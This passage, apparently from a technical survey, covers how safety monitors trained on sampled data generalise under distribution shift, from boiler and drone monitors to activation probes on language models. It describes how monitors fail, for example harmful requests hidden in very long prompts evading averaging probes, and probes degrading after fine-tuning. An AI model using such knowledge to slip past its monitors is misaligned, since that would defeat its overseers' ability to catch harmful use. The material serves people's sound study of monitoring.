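Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such exponential growth can occur even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a policy that copies the expert closely enough makes at least one of them unstable. Doing nothing would keep both stable but not imitate the expert. The result covers smooth policies that respond only to the current state and either use no randomness or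 add random noise with the same distribution in every state.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that in stable systems, carrying out several planned actions before looking at the state again is enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially. In less stable systems, adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording the demonstrations prevents this growth, because the data then include the expert's corrections of small deviations. The noise widens the coverage of $P$ without the repeated queries that DAgger needs.

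### From policies to monitors

A passive monitor, whose flags only go into a log, does not cause errors to compound. If it errs on 0.1% of deployment states, it makes 0.1 errors per 100 steps on average. Correlation between states can concentrate these errors in a few runs, but it does not change their average number. Feedback that the monitor did not cause can still harm its accuracy, for example if it monitors an imitation-learning policy that drifts into unfamiliar states.

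A monitor that halts the system has a larger effect. Suppose it wrongly flags each safe state with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, and every flag ends the run. By the sum given earlier, a safe run of 100 steps then loses an average of 4.9 steps to false alarms. These errors do not compound, because the first false alarm ends the run, but all the remaining steps are lost. If a flag instead hands control to a backup controller, the system may enter states absent from the monitor's training data, and errors can compound if the monitor is less accurate there.

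Halting also changes the data for the next monitor. Suppose boiler pressures are again uniform between 0 and 1, and a valve opens as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, so the log contains only pressures below the threshold. With the correct threshold of 0.8, the log contains no unsafe states. If engineers retrain on this log alone, using the same tie-breaking rule as before, ERM sets the threshold to 1, which effectively switches the monitor off. Unsafe pressures return, and the next retraining moves the threshold back to about 0.8. The threshold returns to 1 whenever a log contains no unsafe states. Keeping all earlier data, as DAgger does, prevents this. It does not help a monitor whose first threshold is too cautious, such as 0.7, if no earlier data cover pressures between 0.7 and 0.8, because the valve keeps those safe pressures out of the log.

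Updates to the system also change its states, even if the monitor is passive. A new controller may run the boiler at different pressures, and further training of a language model can alter the activations that a probe reads.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of states and labels that results from deploying the rule $\theta$. The performative risk is the rule's deployment risk when $Q = \mathcal{D}(\theta)$:

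$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(h_\theta(x), y)].$$

A rule $\theta_s$ is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower risk on the distribution that $\theta_s$ itself produces:

$$\theta_s \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_s)}\,[\ell(h_\theta(x), y)].$$

Retraining on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_s)$ then gives no reason to change the rule. The theory assumes that a given rule always produces the same distribution, so it does not cover updates to the system itself.

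In one of their examples, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower defaults with probability $0.6 + 0.2q$, where $q$ is the bank's prediction. If the bank predicts 70%, then 74% of borrowers default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the default rate to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both converge to the stable point of 75%.

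A stable rule may not have the lowest performative risk. At the stable point, the expected squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 83.3% lowers it to 0.1833 because it raises the default rate to 76.7%, which makes the outcome more predictable. Low performative risk can therefore be a poor objective. In the boiler example, a monitor that opens the valve at a pressure of 0.3 makes no errors on the states in its log, so it is stable and has the lowest possible performative risk, but it leaves the boiler practically unusable. Stability alone guarantees even less, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the rule with the highest performative risk.

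Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution responds only weakly to changes in the rule. Interventions that start at a fixed threshold can violate the last condition. Suppose operators intervene whenever the predicted probability of an accident exceeds 50%, and an accident happens exactly when they don't. Then no prediction is stable. A prediction of 100% prevents the accident, so retraining on the latest outcome lowers the prediction to 0%. The accident then happens, and retraining raises the prediction to 100% again.

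Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that one can always achieve stability, however the distribution responds, by choosing at random among the rules that a no-regret algorithm has produced. Retraining on all past outcomes is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is the squared error. In the accident example, its predictions settle near 50% and an accident happens in about half the rounds. The random mixture of these predictions is stable, but a constant prediction of 100% would prevent every accident, even though it would be wrong every time.

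## Monitors trained on sampled states of physical systems

The boiler monitor checks only the current pressure. A monitor for a vehicle or machine usually has to predict failures, because a drone that is falling fast may be unable to avoid a crash well before it reaches the ground. The monitor predicts whether the system can get from its current state to a failure within a time limit. If the system can, the state counts as unsafe.

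Engineers can use a mathematical model of the system to compute the label for any state, but the computation is usually too slow to repeat while the system is running. They therefore label a sample of states offline and train a classifier on it. They choose the training distribution $P$ themselves, the labels contain practically no noise, and more data requires only computing time.

### Labelling states with an oracle

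Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, developed this approach for systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as when a cruise controller changes from accelerating to braking. Their oracle, the program that supplies the labels, can simply simulate a system whose current state fully determines its future. For other systems it uses dReal, a solver that can prove statements about nonlinear equations:

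1. The oracle tries to prove that no failure is reachable within the time limit. If it succeeds, the state is safe.
2. Otherwise, it tries to prove that a failure is reachable. If it succeeds, the state is unsafe.
3. If neither proof succeeds, the state counts as unsafe as a precaution. This never happened in the experiments.

The main classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and takes about a millisecond to classify a state. Phan and colleagues tested it on six simulated systems with 2 to 29 variables, usually with 20,000 training states and 10,000 test states.

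### Choosing which states to label

The simplest sampler makes every state in a given range equally likely. With uniform sampling, most of the labelled states can be ones that the system never visits. If normal operation keeps each of ten variables within half of its range, the visited region is 1/1,024 of the sampled region, and only about 20 of 20,000 uniform samples fall inside it. With 29 variables, as in the helicopter model, practically none would. A classifier can still do well in the visited region, but only if the pattern it learns elsewhere also holds there.

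Dynamics-aware sampling is instead meant to reproduce the deployment distribution $Q$. It simulates many runs from the system's usual initial states, continues them past the time limit, and samples from the states they visit. But a well-designed system rarely visits unsafe states. If one visited state in 10,000 is unsafe, a training set of 20,000 contains two unsafe examples on average. For this reason, Phan and colleagues advise against training only on visited states.

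Balanced sampling makes half of the training examples unsafe states. Safe states are sampled uniformly, while unsafe ones come from starting at a failure and running the system's equations backwards in time, since every state along the way can lead to that failure. This produces as many unsafe examples as needed but distorts the base rate. On a balanced test set, the cruise-control classifier missed no unsafe states and raised 6 false alarms among about 5,000 safe states, a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. If the rates stayed the same in operation and one state in 10,000 were unsafe, there would be 12 false alarms for each real one. The rates could also change, because running backwards from failures may not produce the same mix of unsafe states as normal operation.

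Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) used an earlier compromise in *How to Learn a Model Checker*. They sampled training states uniformly and added more from a small region around each unsafe state they found. On uniformly sampled test sets, the best classifiers reached accuracies of 99.82% to 100% on three systems. However, the added states are similar to each other, so they carry less information than independent ones, and the method cannot find an unsafe region that the uniform samples missed entirely.

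### Fifty times more data

On four of the six systems, the network trained on 20,000 uniform states was wrong on less than 0.2% of test states. The error was higher on the other two, which were models of a helicopter and a car's powertrain. With 1 million training states instead of 20,000, the helicopter error fell from 1.51% to 0.08%, a factor of 19, and the powertrain error fell from 3.32% to 0.75%, a factor of 4.4. An error proportional to $1/n$ would have fallen by a factor of 50, and one proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ by a factor of about 7.

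The powertrain error fell more slowly than either rate, but this does not contradict the theory, because the rates apply only to the error in excess of that of the best rule in the class. A network with 30 hidden neurons may not be able to represent the true boundary. If the best such network errs on 0.33% of powertrain states, the rest of the error fell by a factor of 7, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ predicts. If it errs on 0.70%, the rest fell by a factor of about 50, as $1/n$ predicts. We cannot tell which is the case from only two sample sizes.

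The helicopter result is also uncertain because its 0.08% error rate comes from only 8 mistakes among 10,000 test states. The 99% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the true improvement could be from 8-fold to more than 50-fold.

The class of rules mattered as much as the amount of data. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training state misclassified 33% of helicopter states after training on 20,000 examples, compared with 1.51% for the network. The helicopter states have 29 dimensions, so even the nearest example is usually far away.

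### Testing on the states a system visits

Phan and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 uniform and 10,000 visited states and tested them on 10,000 states from the dynamics-aware sampler. The table compares the results with those of networks trained and tested on uniform states only.

| System | Failure to avoid | Accuracy on uniform states | Accuracy on visited states | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
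| Neuron model | Voltage falls below its resting range | 99.81% | 99.91% | +0.10 |
| Pendulum on a cart | Leans by more than 45° | 99.98% | 99.93% | −0.05 |
| Quadcopter | Hits the ground | 99.83% | 99.84% | +0.01 |
| Cruise control | Falls 1 m/s or more below the set speed | 99.95% | 99.14% | −0.81 |
| Powertrain | Air-fuel ratio is more than 50% off target | 96.68% | 100% | +3.32 |
| Helicopter | Hits the ground | 98.49% | 98.77% | +0.28 |

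A different mix of states can make the task harder or easier. The error rose from 0.05% to 0.86% for the cruise controller but fell to zero for the powertrain, which suggests that the powertrain mostly visits states that are easy to classify.

These changes are not shift gaps as defined earlier, because each row compares two different networks. The second network's training set was half visited states, which limits its shift gap. If $u$ is the uniform density and $q$ the density of visited states, the density ratio is

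$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 q(x)} \le 2,$$

so the deployment risk is at most twice the population risk. Since the cruise-control network erred on 0.86% of visited states, it must have erred on about 0.43% or more of the states in its own training mix. Its shift gap was thus at most about 0.43 percentage points. Mixing in visited states is a cheap protection against mismatch, but it works only if the simulated runs resemble real operation.

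The perfect score on the powertrain may be weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the test set contained 50 unsafe states, a monitor that caught all of them could still have a miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Sequential tests

Phan and colleagues used Wald's sequential probability ratio test to certify a trained classifier. One target was that misses should make up at most 0.2% of all states. For this target, the test compares two hypotheses, a miss share of 0.1% and one of 0.3%, and draws test states until the results are 99 times as likely under one as under the other. This limits the chance of a wrong decision to about 1% if the true share is below 0.1% or above 0.3%.

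A miss is three times as likely under the second hypothesis, so each miss multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3. Every other state multiplies it by 0.997/0.999. With $k$ misses, the classifier therefore passes after about

$$m \approx 2{,}293 + 549k$$

states. The main network passed after 2,300 states on three systems, which corresponds to no misses, and after 2,900 on the neuron model, which corresponds to one. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.6 million states for an error bar of 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence. The sequential test is so much cheaper because it takes advantage of the low error rate and only answers a yes-or-no question.

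The second target was an accuracy of at least 99.7%. Phan and colleagues ran 48 tests, covering six types of classifier, four systems and both targets. Only three tests needed more than 10,000 states, and the longest took 28,500. The main network was the only classifier to pass all eight of its tests. The tests left out the helicopter and powertrain because classifiers trained on 20,000 states from those systems clearly fell short of the targets.

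The miss shares are fractions of all test states. Balanced sampling made half of these states unsafe, so a share of 0.3% means that the monitor missed 0.6% of the unsafe states. Like the certificates for language models, the tests apply only to the distribution from which the test states were drawn. A certificate for normal operation would require testing on states the system visits. If few of those were unsafe, even a monitor that never flags anything could meet both targets.

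### Retraining on discovered misses

Phan and colleagues also searched for states that their classifiers miss. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates its best candidates, to find states where the network's output differed most from the true label. They added the misses to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the search until it found none. Unlike DAgger, this method adds states on which the monitor errs, even if the system never visits them.

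For the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter models, the search stopped finding misses after 5 to 10 rounds, and false alarms rose only slightly. For the powertrain, the search kept finding about 70 misses per round. After 150 rounds, the share of missed states had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89% of all states, or about 13 additional false alarms for each miss avoided.

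Lowering the monitor's threshold was simpler than retraining and worked better in this case. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and by default the monitor flags states that score 0.5 or more. Lowering this threshold to 0.34 reduced the powertrain monitor's misses from 0.33% to 0.21% and its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The reduction in misses was two-thirds of what retraining achieved, and it added only about two false alarms per miss avoided.

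Phan and colleagues prove that retraining eventually eliminates all misses with high probability, but they assume that the search always finds a miss if one exists. The proof also uses a bound by Vapnik that applies to independent samples from one distribution, but the search selects states on which the current network fails. The theorem therefore supports the method only weakly, and the measured results are more informative.

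### When the monitor sees only part of the state

A real monitor usually reads a few noisy sensors. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) trained networks to predict failures from short sequences of such readings. In their 28-variable helicopter model, the monitor receives only a noisy measurement of altitude.

One training set contained 50,000 independent sequences. Another contained 500,000 overlapping windows, 100 from each of 5,000 long runs, which is closer to the data a monitor receives in operation. Despite having ten times as many sequences, the second set mostly led to lower accuracy. For one type of monitor, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.5% on the pendulum and from 98.9% to 95.7% on a system of three water tanks, but hardly changed on a model of enzyme activity.

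Cairoli and colleagues suggest that the overlapping windows cover the state space poorly. The design effect from the previous section is consistent with this, since 500,000 such windows provide less information about an error rate than 50,000 independent sequences if the correlation within a run exceeds about 0.09. However, the test sets changed along with the training sets, so some of the drop may come from harder test cases. The network architecture may also have been poorly suited to sequential data.

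To simulate a change in deployment, the variance of the sensor noise was raised to 0.25, compared with 0.01 in training for the water tanks. Accuracy fell, and so did the share of errors that a second classifier recognised from the monitor's uncertainty. But the second classifier also rejected more predictions as unreliable. An operator can observe this rise without labels, so it can serve as a warning that the sensors have changed.

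The team also retrained their monitors on the states whose predictions had been rejected. This reduced the average rejection rate from 11% to 8% for one type of monitor and from 9% to 6% for the other. However, selecting uncertain states changes the training distribution, which invalidated the monitors' statistical guarantee. In tests, the monitors still performed better than the guaranteed level.

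### Caution about rarely visited states

*Neural Predictive Monitoring* assumes that a system's current state determines its future. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead studied systems that behave randomly, such as an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles may cross. They sampled complete runs from a simulator and counted how often each state followed another. At deployment the system behaved as it had in the simulator, but the monitor received only noisy observations.

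For each possible transition, the method estimates an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a tenth of visits to some state lead directly to a failure, the interval for that transition starts at 1% to 99%, and this initial guess counts as much as ten visits. The interval narrows to 5.5% to 54.5% after 10 visits, 9.1% to 18.9% after 90, and 9.9% to 10.9% after 990. The monitor reports the highest risk compatible with the intervals, so it overestimates the danger where it has little data.

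On a benchmark in which one robot observes another, ordinary Markov models with single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the test cases, while the interval-based monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest on a benchmark with regions that random runs rarely reach, where the ordinary models rated some very dangerous situations as low-risk.

Skurka and colleagues also directed the simulator towards regions where the estimated risk was still uncertain. On one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference on an airport benchmark. This sampling changes $P$ considerably but does not bias the estimates, because the probability of moving from one state to the next does not depend on how the simulation reached the first.

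This argument fails if the model leaves out a relevant variable. The probability of the next state then depends on the hidden variable, whose distribution can change when different regions are sampled. The team's proof that the monitor converges to the best possible one also requires all the state variables. When the team removed some of these variables from a snakes-and-ladders benchmark, the interval-based monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On their largest benchmarks, with more than 10,000 states, every learned monitor was far from ideal, possibly because failures were much rarer there.

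### Learning the dynamics from images

Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of an open bag, are hard to describe with equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm's monitor to prevent such spills. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts how compressed camera images will change after each action. They then trained a classifier to recognise failures in the compressed images. Finally, they used reinforcement learning within the world model to estimate which states are unsafe, meaning that no sequence of actions can still avoid a failure.

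The method was first tested on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, using 2,000 runs with random steering. The image-based monitor had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.984, and a similar monitor with access to the car's true position scored 0.987. The image-based monitor missed fewer unsafe states (1.4% against 5.0%) but falsely flagged more safe ones (2.7% against 1.0%).

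When the training runs contained no right turns, the monitor flagged states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The missing data concerned a way to escape, so the gap caused false alarms. Missing data about failures is more dangerous. Nakamura and colleagues note that their monitor can only prevent failures that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures.

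The robot arm data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, all recorded with a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. When the monitor could override a poorly trained control policy, spills fell from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. The arm then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, under changed conditions. The monitor still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer.

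A new colour changes the camera image but not how the bag behaves, much as the season did not matter to the monitor that used only pressure. A stiffer bag can turn a safe movement into a spill. If the image encoder treats the two kinds of bag as similar, the change in stiffness amounts to a concept shift, and the monitor would not learn about it from more runs with red Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis, because they tested only a few bags.

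### Failure probes for a robot policy

A monitor can also read the internal activations of the network that controls a robot. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of OpenVLA to recognise steps shortly before a failure. OpenVLA is a policy with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into actions.

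Each condition had 100 simulated episodes. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed episodes, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that it scored a random step shortly before a failure above a random earlier step 97.2% of the time. Shifting the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, lowered the AUROC to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so that condition could not test the probe.

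The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the figure of 0.972 may partly reflect situations the probe had seen in training and does not measure performance on new episodes. Splitting by run normally prevents this problem, but here even a split by episode would not be enough, because a second run can recreate the same episode. The shifted-camera test also shares these starting positions, so the drop to 0.689 is not a clean estimate of the shift gap either.

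Alarms were also frequent despite a high AUROC. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that about 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes scored above it, and the best probe still issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes even without a monitor. Mahato and Ren checked the threshold on the same episodes they used to set it, so the false-alarm rate on new episodes is unknown.

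## Monitors trained on the activations of language models

The OpenVLA probes read the activations of a network that controls a robot. Developers use the same kind of monitor on language models, for example to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. A probe adds little to the cost of running the system because it needs only a small calculation on activations the model already computes while reading a prompt. Having a second language model judge every conversation can double that cost.

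### Training a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they trained probes at Google DeepMind, which now uses such monitors on its Gemini models. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a labelled conversation and record its activations at one layer, about halfway through the network. Each of the $T$ tokens yields a vector $z_j$, typically of several thousand numbers.
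2. Multiply each vector by the same weights $w$, average the results over the conversation and add a constant $b$:
$$f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w\cdot z_j + b.$$
3. Choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average logistic loss over all labelled conversations.
4. Use separate validation data to choose the threshold above which $f$ triggers an alarm.

The third step is ERM with the language model held fixed. In the fourth, the developer chooses how much weight to give each kind of error. The DeepMind team gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses, because attacks are rare.

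Activations contain no information that is missing from the text, since the model computes them from it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proves that an unrestricted classifier with access to everything observable can therefore do at least as well as any probe. Developers of probes hope that the activations already represent the relevant property in a form that a simple rule can detect after training on a few labelled examples. With so few examples, however, a linear probe can fit any labels, as an earlier section showed, so a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that the probe will generalise.

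Labelled conversations are scarcest for the behaviour that operators most want to detect, so developers usually ask another language model to write examples of both classes. This creates a mismatch, because $P$ is whatever the generator writes from a particular prompt and $Q$ is real traffic. Generating more conversations with the same prompt shrinks the sampling gap but does not change $P$, so the mismatch remains.

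### How many synthetic conversations are enough

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how probe performance grows with the number of synthetic training examples. Each probe had to recognise one of three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training data. For each concept and generator, Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and tested them on fourteen separate collections of conversations. The main experiments used the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open 27-billion-parameter model.

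The table shows the AUROC, averaged over generators and test collections, when the generators received a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. The last column is for probes trained on the test distributions themselves, using cross-validation.

| Concept | 10 samples | 80 samples | 590 samples | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
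| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

To compare learning curves that start and end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}},$$

where $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level that the curve approaches and $k$ is its steepness. At $n = m$ the probe has made half of its total gain, so $m$ is called the half-gain size. Its median was 22 conversations for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

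A small half-gain size does not mean that the probe ends up accurate. The high-stakes curves were nearly flat after 170 samples, at an AUROC about 0.05 below that of training on the test distribution. On one test set, made up of conversations in which the model calls software tools, increasing the training samples from 80 to 590 raised the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.82. More synthetic data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

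Changing the prompt could have a larger effect. When the prompt gave only a definition and an example of instruction following, performance with one generator's data fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590. With the detailed description, 590 samples from the same generator gave 0.88. The fall resembles the resonance example, in which more data made ERM more reliably choose the best rule for the wrong distribution, although Checkervarty did not test this explanation.

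Individual half-gain sizes are imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. The ordering of the concepts is better supported. Instruction following also needed the most data when the training conversations were real, and it gained the least from its first 110 samples on the three smaller models. The concept and the test collection together explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The choice of generator, monitored model and prompt explained less than 10%, although among the instruction-following tests alone the generator mattered about as much as the test collection.

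### The coverage test

Instruction following might need more data because it is a harder concept. Alternatively, it might be a collection of kinds of conversation that teach a probe little about each other. Its six kinds include needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document, and answers that repeat an earlier reply instead of addressing a new question. Checkervarty separated the two explanations as follows:

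1. Tag each training conversation with its kind, where each kind corresponds to one test collection.
2. For a given target kind, build three training sets: conversations of that kind only, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind.
3. Trace a learning curve for each set, always testing on the target kind.
4. Divide the half-gain size of the mixture by that of the target kind alone. If all kinds are interchangeable, the ratio is 1. If there are $K$ equally common kinds and none helps with another, it is about $K$, because only one conversation in $K$ is useful.
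5. Compare how much the AUROC improves with the full mixture and with the mixture that leaves out the target kind.

| Concept and training data | Half-gain size, target kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Median ratio | Gain kept without the target kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% |
| Harmful, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% |
| High-stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% |
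| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% |

(Each entry is a median over separate comparisons, so the ratio column is not the quotient of the two columns before it.)

Within one kind of conversation, the three concepts need similar amounts of data. Instruction following needs only about 1.6 times as many samples as the other two, compared with about ten times as many with synthetic mixtures. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds of conversation accounts for 79% of the difference with synthetic mixtures and 66% with real conversations.

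The density ratio from the earlier sections gives a first estimate of how many times more training samples are needed. If deployment contains only one of six equally common kinds of training data, the ratio is 6, because only one training sample in six is of the useful kind. The measured factor for instruction following is close to this. For high-stakes situations, which have four kinds, the ratio is 4, but the measured factor is little more than 1. Training on clinical notes evidently also helps the probe on chatbot conversations. This fits Hanneke and Kpotufe's objection that a large density ratio does not necessarily matter for learning.

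Developers can estimate transfer before they have seen any real traffic. They train a probe on one kind of synthetic conversation, test it on the other kinds and calculate the AUROC $a$. Checkervarty's estimate of the ratio in step 4 is

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-a),$$

which is 1 for perfect transfer and $K$ when transfer is no better than chance. For instruction following, synthetic data give $a = 0.80$ and an estimate of 3.0, but the measured ratio for a typical kind was 6.3. With real conversations, $a$ is 0.59 and the estimate of 5.1 is close to the measured 4.7. Transfer looked better on synthetic data for all three concepts, perhaps because conversations by one generator share a style. A budget based on synthetic data alone can therefore be too small. The test also covers only the kinds on the developer's list, so it cannot reveal a blind spot that nobody thought of.

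### When unsafe examples are rare

Some kinds of misbehaviour may be so rare that developers have only a handful of confirmed cases, alongside thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the additional harmless examples help. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negative ones or all that were available. The tasks were to recognise spam emails, with 1,750 negative examples available, and dishonest answers by a 70-billion-parameter model, with 340 available.

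Using all the negative examples raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate fell by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. These figures are for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, so they may slightly overstate the gains. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC advantage almost disappeared.

The results were weaker on a second spam dataset, of text messages instead of emails. The additional negative emails raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 3.1 points. A probe trained on many harmless emails learns what harmless emails look like, but harmless text messages can look different. The paper's title is therefore too optimistic for deployments where the traffic differs from the training data.

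Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples in this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times the original number, performance declined on average. They suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style.

Another way to deal with scarce data is to give the probe better inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features chosen from many thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe that uses only the relevant features might need fewer examples and rely less on accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks.

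One study tried five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, and kept the one with the best validation score. It then added probes based on sparse autoencoders to the options. On average, this brought no meaningful improvement at any training size between 2 and 1,024 examples, or at any share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.

Eight further tests changed the inputs, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression often performed better on the changed inputs than the sparse autoencoder probe. Attempts to explain this gave mixed results. On two of the tasks, removing features that seemed irrelevant raised the AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. Readable features can therefore help someone find an accidental pattern that a probe has learned, although they did not prevent probes from learning such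 patterns.

### Short training prompts and long prompts in use

The DeepMind study measured a mismatch in prompt length in a system close to production. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. Users can also submit very long prompts, so the team hid harmful requests in large amounts of code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens.

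| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Architecture found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

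The linear probe fails because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +3, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a positive average. The request scores +3 on its own, but almost exactly −1 when surrounded by 900,000 tokens of harmless code. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the weights still sum to 1, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones.

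Training on long prompts cut the share of missed long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive because their activations do not fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for architectures that could generalise from short prompts. The one they selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. In the example above, a window inside the harmful request still scores +3, however much code surrounds it.

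Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score highly. If each harmless window independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The last row of the table shows how severe this problem can be. It is the same selection effect described in the section on sample size, with windows in place of rules.

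The training set contained no long prompts, so the density ratio for long prompts is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. The new architectures succeed because they are built on the correct assumption that a harmful passage remains harmful whatever surrounds it. But the team designed them after finding this failure, and another mismatch might require a different assumption.

Ordinary held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the attention probe did as well as any other architecture in the study on public datasets where training and test data came from the same distribution. This supports testing on the kinds of input expected in deployment, even when training on them is too expensive.

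### When the monitored model changes

A probe's inputs can also change when the model is updated, even if the conversations stay the same. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small adaptor. Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two original models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and applied them unchanged after such updates (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*). The probes monitored for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse.

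| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, while probes for requests the model should refuse had them in only 8%. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle personal information differently, which probably explains part of this difference.

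These figures are less precise than the number of cases suggests. The 720 LoRA cases come from 24 combinations of model, monitor and adaptor, each measured at six layers and with five overlapping training samples. Duan's interval of 40–47% assumes that the cases are independent. If outcomes within a combination had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 15.5 and the margin of error about 14 percentage points, which would still leave a clear contrast with quantisation.

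AUROC can also understate how much performance a monitor loses at the low false-alarm rates where it has to operate. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

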